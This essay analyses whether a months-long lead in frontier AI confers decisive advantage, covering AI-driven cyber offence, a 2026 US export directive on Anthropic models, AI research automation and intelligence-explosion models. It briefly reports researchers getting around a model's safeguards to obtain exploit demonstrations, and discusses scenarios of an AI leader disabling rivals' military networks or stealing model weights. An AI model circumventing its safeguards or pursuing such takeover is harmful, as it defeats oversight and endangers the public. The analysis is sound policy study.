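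Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability q, independently of the other. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which happens with probability q(1 − q). The attacker then has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
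|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The same formula gives the effect of a deficit. If the stronger side finds 90% of flaws and the weaker side finds 50%, the stronger side has a usable flaw over 99% of the time when it attacks, compared with 40% for the weaker side. The weaker side is at a large disadvantage but can still attack.

Real conditions change the result in both directions. Two sides with similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, but new code keeps adding flaws for the attacker to exploit. Murphy and Stone's main objection is that the later, safer stage requires defenders to invest, and trailing-edge organisations do not. Those organisations may face attackers with 2026 models without having improved their own defences.

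### Two patching speeds

The numbers in this illustration are invented. State A leads state B by six months, or 26 weeks, and 1,000 organisations in each state run the same program. In week 0, A's AI finds a serious flaw in the program that B's AI can find and exploit only from week 26. If A reports the flaw, the developer issues a patch in week 2. If A keeps it secret, B finds and reports it in week 26, and the developer issues the patch in week 28. As organisations install the patch, the number still exposed halves every two weeks if patching is fast and every 12 weeks if it is slow.

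| Organisations still exposed in each state | Fast patching | Slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the flaw: week 26 | fewer than 1 | 250 |
| A keeps it secret: week 26 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A keeps it secret: week 40 | 16 | 500 |
| A keeps it secret: week 52 | fewer than 1 | 250 |

If A uses its lead to defend itself, fast patching can close the flaw almost everywhere before B is able to attack, while slow patching leaves a quarter of A's organisations exposed when B catches up. If A attacks instead, B's patching speed makes no difference for the first 28 weeks, because there is no patch to install. After that, A has months of extra time to attack if B patches slowly.

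A cannot use the same flaw for both defence and attack. A public patch also protects B, while keeping the flaw secret leaves A's own organisations exposed once B catches up. The US government has a formal procedure, the vulnerabilities equities process, for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its spies. ChinaTalk describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private version. Anthropic gave its findings to software makers, which reduced what anyone, including the US government, could do with those flaws.

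### What governments did in 2026

According to the Hindustan Times summary of the New York Times' reporting, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, used Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Critical tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks were still under way. The summary describes events up to at least mid-August, four months after Anthropic announced the model. If the summary is accurate, much of the expected lead had passed while the agency was still learning what the model could do, although secret operations may have gone further than reporters knew.

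A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI made adoption harder. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but about a month later it said they need not do so immediately. One former senior official compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament". CIA director John Ratcliffe said the comparison with "digital nuclear weapons" was not misplaced.

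On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, and that they cited no secret sources. The warning is best read as an informed forecast, and it implies that the agencies did not expect the leading companies to keep these abilities to themselves for long.

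Reports of Chinese operations suggest that hackers can achieve a lot with weaker models. In early July, attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days, according to the Israeli security firm Dream. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not tell which model they used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but reported no disruption. Lee, who describes the case, also cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. For this kind of espionage, the benefit of AI seems to rise gradually with the model's ability, and a follower several months behind gets much of that benefit.

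### The June 2026 directive

The United States briefly tried to stop foreigners from using its strongest models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, 2026).

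Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports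 that every weaker model the company tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the method gave foreign intelligence services nothing they could not already get from weaker models, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release of technology, because users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or code. An Anthropic customer sued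 on 23 June. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations while talks on wider access continued. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online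 after a two-week government standoff*.

Unlike chip controls, restricting access to a model can keep a rival from using it directly or copying it through distillation. But while the June order was in force, defenders in the United States and allied countries also lost access to the models. The order did not affect DeepSeek and the other open models that Chinese hackers could run without permission.

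## Whether automating AI research has a tipping point

A lead in cyber offence ends when the follower catches up, but a lead in AI research might grow because the leader could use its better AI to improve its AI faster. Believers in the dominance doctrine claim that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do all the work of AI research, and that a developer whose AI falls just short of that level will miss the acceleration.

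The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The term now means rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a version that needs no new chips. AI systems able to replace a developer's research staff look for better software, which includes training methods, model designs and data. Better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which find the next improvement sooner.

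*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that I. J. Good was too confident when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Even with full automation, progress might not accelerate if improvements become harder to find or if the work has to wait for something else, such as computing power. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which ability would become infinite in a finite time. It asks whether a less extreme possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, could occur, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

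Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample is small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts.

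A tipping point could have either of two causes. People may slow the research until AI learns the last tasks they still do, or each gain from automated research may produce a larger one.

### The last tasks that people do

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people, the job speeds up by a factor of

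1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does its share almost instantly, f/s shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI almost instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

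If AI does its tasks almost instantly, automating the first 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast, and automating the next 9% makes it ten times faster again. The final tasks matter most because they take up nearly all the remaining time. But there is hardly a tipping point if AI works only ten times as fast as people, because automating the last 1% then raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10.

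Even if AI did its share of the work almost instantly, research could still speed up gradually. If the share left to people halved every six months, the maximum speed of research would double every six months. A sudden jump requires the remaining share to be a single hard task, or a few closely related ones, that AI learns all at once.

Moving people to the remaining tasks also makes the change less abrupt. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and ten of them do the only work that AI cannot. If AI takes over everything else and the other 90 sit idle, the laboratory produces no more than before, because every project still has to wait for the same ten people. Output would rise only when AI learned the last tasks, and then all at once. If the 90 can join the ten, output may rise up to tenfold before AI learns those tasks. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI automates 95% of tasks, and the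 last 5% then get 20 times as much human effort as today. They think this could multiply total research effort many times over before AI can do everything.

This has limits because few of the 90 may be good at the remaining work, and people who crowd onto one problem get in each other's way. If output rose only with the square root of the number of people, ten times as many people would produce about 3.2 times as much.

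Anthropic says it has already run into Amdahl's law in its own work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. AI has begun to take over part of that review too, as Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes. Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* that such a review of every past change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

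The last research task to be automated may be what researchers call taste, which means choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and noticing when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic considers this the main advantage people still have over AI. It says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce such judgement, but notes that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress between them comes from routine trial and error.

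### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Automating every task would remove the human bottleneck, but progress would then accelerate only if AI researchers multiplied faster than improvements became harder to find. Eth and Davidson show this with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers.

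In one version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, so the researchers need 2 papers, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. In another version, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and taken literally, the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, progress continues at a steady pace.

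For real research, the two authors use a parameter called r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. They count software as having doubled if the same chips can run twice as many AI systems, or if the systems improve by an equivalent amount.

To double software, researchers have to multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). But after each doubling, AI researchers on the same chips do twice as much work in a month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses this formula and the authors' illustrative assumption that the first doubling takes a month.

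| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 doublings |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 doublings |
| 1 | the same | 12 doublings |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | formula reaches infinity after 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | formula reaches infinity after 3 months |

In practice, physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity, and r would fall as AI systems approached those limits. Nobody knows how far the limits are above the first AI systems that can do all of AI research.

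The rows for 0.8, 1.4 and 2.4 come from the estimate that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant. Epoch AI compared growth in the efficiency of image recognition software with growth in the number of researchers in the field. It obtained a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The data are therefore compatible with both a loop that fades and one that explodes within months.

Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the use of data in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these fields have little to do with current AI models. Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, from dividing 28% annual growth in efficiency by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers.

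Their own best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. The range is this high partly because they argue that the measurements miss two sources of progress: improvements made after the main training run and gains in what models can do at all. They think each might double r. These adjustments are judgements, and without them the evidence that r exceeds 1 is fairly weak.

Whether r is above or below 1 also matters less at first than later. After three months, the formula gives two complete doublings if r is 0.8 and three if r is 1.4. Even if r is 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson say this is in the same range as the yearly progress of the best AI systems today, including gains from more and better chips. Progress could therefore be fast for a while even if the feedback loop eventually fades.

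### Experiments and computing power

These estimates of r come from years in which researchers' computing power grew rapidly, and they used much of it for experiments. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If researchers found better algorithms mainly because they could run more experiments, a huge number of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

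Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also check their designs for mistakes before running them, stop uninformative runs early and concentrate on methods that need little compute. Eth and Davidson concede that reducing the compute per experiment would help less if useful experiments had to grow along with the best models.

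Attempts to settle the question with data have failed so far. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research which found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for very large models and 1.5 for small ones. If this pattern held in its most extreme form, a better algorithm would add nothing until a developer had enough compute to use it, and an acceleration based only on software would soon stall.

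An acceleration could also end because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, reducing the compute for one of them to zero only doubles overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of human labor. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are easy to test, after which further gains depend on progress in the rest.

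### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most evidence on how far AI research has been automated comes from the laboratories automating it. Anthropic's is the most detailed. In September 2026 it introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

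To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several degrees of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned its level.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution by itself, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

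*When AI builds itself* gives two more data series from inside Anthropic. One is the share of the most open-ended coding sessions in which Claude did what the user wanted without correction. The other concerns research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had the better idea.

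The last column of the table estimates transition width in the same way as for test scores.

| Measure at Anthropic | Change | Period | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude "leads" | under 1% to 26% | February to August 2026 | under 7.5 |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | 26% to 76% | six months to May 2026 | 12 |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% to 64% | November 2025 to April 2026 | about 41 |

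The share of work that Claude leads rose about as abruptly as would be expected from a sharp threshold. But part of the abruptness may come from how the work was scored, a possibility also raised in the dispute over emergent abilities. Over 90% of the work was already at AL3 or above by August, so much of it may have been just below AL4. If so, a modest improvement across many tasks would have raised many of them to AL4 at about the same time.

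Judgement, the task most likely to be automated last, seems to have improved much more slowly. The judgement data are also the weakest of the three series. They cover 129 cases, so each percentage has a margin of error of more than eight points either way. Anthropic also deliberately chose moments when a person had gone wrong, so the 64% result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A Claude model judged the results in all three series.

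Claude has improved fastest where someone else sets a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

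### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work are smaller when they cover more of the research process. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it says research as a whole is significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

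Amdahl's law can reconcile the last two figures. If AI made some tasks four times as fast and research as a whole less than twice as fast, those tasks made up less than two-thirds of the original work. The rest may consist of waiting for experiments, reviewing results and deciding what to do next. Even if the 26% that Claude leads corresponded to 26% of researchers' time and Claude did it instantly, that alone would make research only 1.35 times as fast.

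Evidence from outside the leading laboratories is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research by AI in 2026 and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

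return to research × extra research effort per unit of ability × extra ability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They put it at about 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. For the last number, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, a one-point gain increases research effort by about 15%, which improves efficiency by about 15% and so adds about one more point.

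The economists have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort an extra point adds, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as those researchers reported, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%.

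That is below the 15% needed. A one-point gain would produce a little over half a point more, then a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the original gain. The feedback would more than double the effect of each improvement but would not sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If research has sped up less than twofold, as Anthropic's Risk Report says, the gain is at most about 4% per point, and the loop is much further from sustaining itself.

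Other plausible inputs give the opposite answer. The economists cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the required gain to 7%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the economists believe that the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be about 17%, enough to meet the condition.

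New data could also lower the estimated return to research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving faster in response, the return is lower than 1.

Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026). They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find overwhelming evidence for none of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The economists' paper also warns that AI may become much better at narrow, easily tested work, such as optimising code, but not at other things. AI research could then accelerate more than military or economic uses do.

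The figures from 2026 show that AI's share of the work has risen steeply, while the speed of research has risen less. They do not show a jump in the pace of progress, and they are too uncertain to show whether one is near.

### A tipping point that may not show

The mathematics suggests that nothing dramatic need happen at the tipping point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, which compares how much each gain in ability helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1, much as in a nuclear chain reaction. The estimate of 9% per point implies a reproduction number of about 0.56.

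A new generation of AI takes months, whereas a chain reaction takes a tiny fraction of a second. In Burtsev's model, the time between generations limits how quickly gains can grow, however much research a developer does. If a generation takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.1, an extra gain in ability takes at least three and a half years to double. At 1.5, it takes about ten months. A developer could therefore pass the tipping point without anyone noticing an acceleration. Rapid progress would not prove that the developer had passed it, because more chips and researchers also speed up progress.

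*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also finds that the time each cycle of the loop takes is crucial. Growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero. This is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, although growth can be faster than exponential without it. Each new model takes months to train, which is therefore a serious obstacle to the more explosive outcomes in the table of r. Eth and Davidson accept that training time would slow progress, but they expect more efficient algorithms to shorten it too.

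Burtsev's tipping point depends on the whole research process, including how quickly people test and adopt what AI produces, so two developers with equally capable models could be on opposite sides of it. Two developers might also reach it together when neither would alone. For example, if each had a reproduction number of 0.8 on its own, and improvements passing between them added 0.3 to each, their combined reproduction number would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

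Better measurements could show an approaching tipping point earlier than test scores do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that current tests mostly cover software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose research ideas. They want companies to record how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing power rather than staff, and how teams with and without AI perform in controlled trials. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its index and to let outside evaluators monitor its key figures.

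## What a follower loses if a rival automates AI research first

The evidence doesn't settle whether automating AI research would speed up progress. If it does, a follower a few months behind would reach the same point a few months later and could then speed up too. What the follower loses depends on how far the leader gets in those months and what the leader does with its head start.

### The claim that months could be decisive

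The best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. He called this plausible but not certain.

Aschenbrenner reasons from the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq but technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

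His claim roughly holds for a lead of two or three years. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress. A six-month lead at that pace would equal only five years. For it to equal 20, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as normal.

Aschenbrenner therefore argues separately that a lead of months could be decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI that roughly matches people from AI that is substantially superhuman. The leader might not need to deploy its first superintelligent systems widely, because they could perhaps shut down the rival's armed forces by hacking. The conversion time would then be very short, but he gives no evidence that this is possible. An attacker would have to disable many separate military networks at once, whereas the 2026 cyber tests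 each covered one simulated network.

Anthropic made a similar claim in a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those cycles have barely begun, so the prediction may still come true, but in late 2026 the followers were only months behind.

### The same lag, a larger gap

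AI ability can be measured by a quantity that doubles, for example the length of the tasks an AI can complete. If ability doubles every D months and a follower always trails by six months, the leader's ability is 2^(6/D) times the follower's. With a doubling every four months, close to the recent growth of METR's time horizon, the ratio is about 2.8. It rises to 8 with a doubling every two months and 64 with a doubling every month.

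A ratio of 64 matters if the extra ability takes the leader past thresholds that the follower has not yet reached. It need not mean 64 times the military power, because more ability adds little to an attack that already works nine times out of ten.

The follower can also accelerate. The next example uses invented numbers. A developer's ability doubles every four months until it automates its research, every month for the following year, and every four months after that because the easy gains have run out. The follower goes through the same stages six months after the leader. The table sets the leader's ability at 1 when it automates its research.

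| Months after the leader automates | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 | 13 times |
| 6 (the follower automates) | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 12 (the leader slows down) | 4,096 | 64 | 64 times |
| 15 | about 6,900 | 512 | 13 times |
| 18 (the follower slows down) | about 11,600 | 4,096 | 2.8 times |

The leader is more than ten times ahead for about 13 months, over twice the six-month lag, and then the gap shrinks to its earlier size. The follower gains each new ability six months after the leader, so the leader has only that long to exploit a particular breakthrough, such as a way into the follower's command networks. It has about a year if it can keep replacing old breakthroughs with new ones.

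A faster explosion would be worse for the follower. With an r of 1.4, the explosion in Eth and Davidson's model takes less than six months, so a leader six months ahead would finish before the follower began. The follower would have the same AI six months after the leader, unless the leader used that time to stop the follower.

A slower acceleration gives the follower more time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A six-month lag would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. But by then, a follower six months behind would also have been accelerating for a year.

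In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models AI ability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the scale in about the last three months. By Gan's formula, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 0.06 points at the start and 0.71 at the end. The inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

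### Kokotajlo's argument and the step he withdrew

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI progress speeds up gradually. Many people who expect gradual acceleration think this couldn't happen because other projects would always be close behind. Kokotajlo assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

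He argued from history that a 30-year technological lead has been enough for world conquest since the Industrial Revolution. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was before, and technology projects often have leads of that length.

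The leader would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and he thought investors would support a project for years without sales. The leader could then hoard its own discoveries while using everything that others published. The rest of the world might make more discoveries in total, but no other project would have access to as many, and the leader's hoard would grow.

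In his illustrative scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. Those figures are three times too high, because with a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months equals 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal the required 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he set out the argument in steps and withdrew the fifth, that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping a lead of 0.3 to 3 years for several years. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time.

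Suppose a follower gains ten ideas a month and the leader has 60 ideas the follower lacks, which puts the leader six months ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 100 ideas a month and can close that gap in about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would then need 600 ideas the follower lacks.

Whether the leader's hoard of ideas grows that fast depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo's review compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

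He concluded that his original argument was wrong. In a discussion below the review, he added that the correction supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still thought that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began. He also thought, with less confidence, that such an advantage was more likely this time than in the past, because spying might not speed up as much as research.

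One reader asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". Much of the disagreement about small leads comes from this question. In the example above, the leader is never more than six months ahead, but its advantage in ability grows from 2.8 times to 64 times. The 64-fold advantage would matter more if a war depended on which side had more advanced weapons, while the six-month lead would matter more if it depended on how long the leader had to build and use them.

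A follower short of chips would also improve more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader doubles its ability every month after automating its research, while the follower automates six months later and doubles only every two months. The leader makes twelve doublings in a year. The follower needs two years, so its lag grows from six months to 18. In Gan's model, a developer with a quarter of the computing power does research half as fast. Chip controls could therefore delay a follower more after AI automates research than before.

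### How the follower could close the gap

A follower might use the leader's model to build the next one. If the leader builds two expensive generations of models to reach a third and then sells access to it, the follower can use the third to help build a fourth without having paid for the first two. The more research a released model can do, the more this helps the follower.

The leader could restrict outsiders' access to its best model by releasing weaker or more specialised models instead, selling products made by the best one, or limiting how much work outsiders can have it do. If capability doubles every month, a model that the leader holds back for three months is only an eighth as capable as its newest one by the time outsiders get it. But these restrictions can lose sales, which Kokotajlo's review lists among the forces that shorten leads, since a project that sells its innovations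 may earn enough to overtake one that hoards them.

Distillation has the same limitation, because a follower can train only on outputs it can get, and it can get none from a model the leader doesn't release. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, hides those models' full reasoning partly to prevent such copying.

A follower could get around this secrecy by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that poor security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. A state that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions. His argument for American dominance therefore depends on much better security than he thought the laboratories had.

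A thief still needs chips to run the model. Aschenbrenner thought China could get enough chips and might build the largest data centres faster than the United States. His reason was that China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. But if Huawei's output is as small as Anthropic's *2028* suggests, China could run far fewer copies of a stolen AI researcher than its American owner could, and would fall behind again unless it kept stealing newer versions.

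The leader may also slow down by choice. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead long enough to pause for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make its AI safer. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. Gan finds that a pause shortens the lead less than one might expect. In his scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

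A follower that cannot catch up can try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would deter the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

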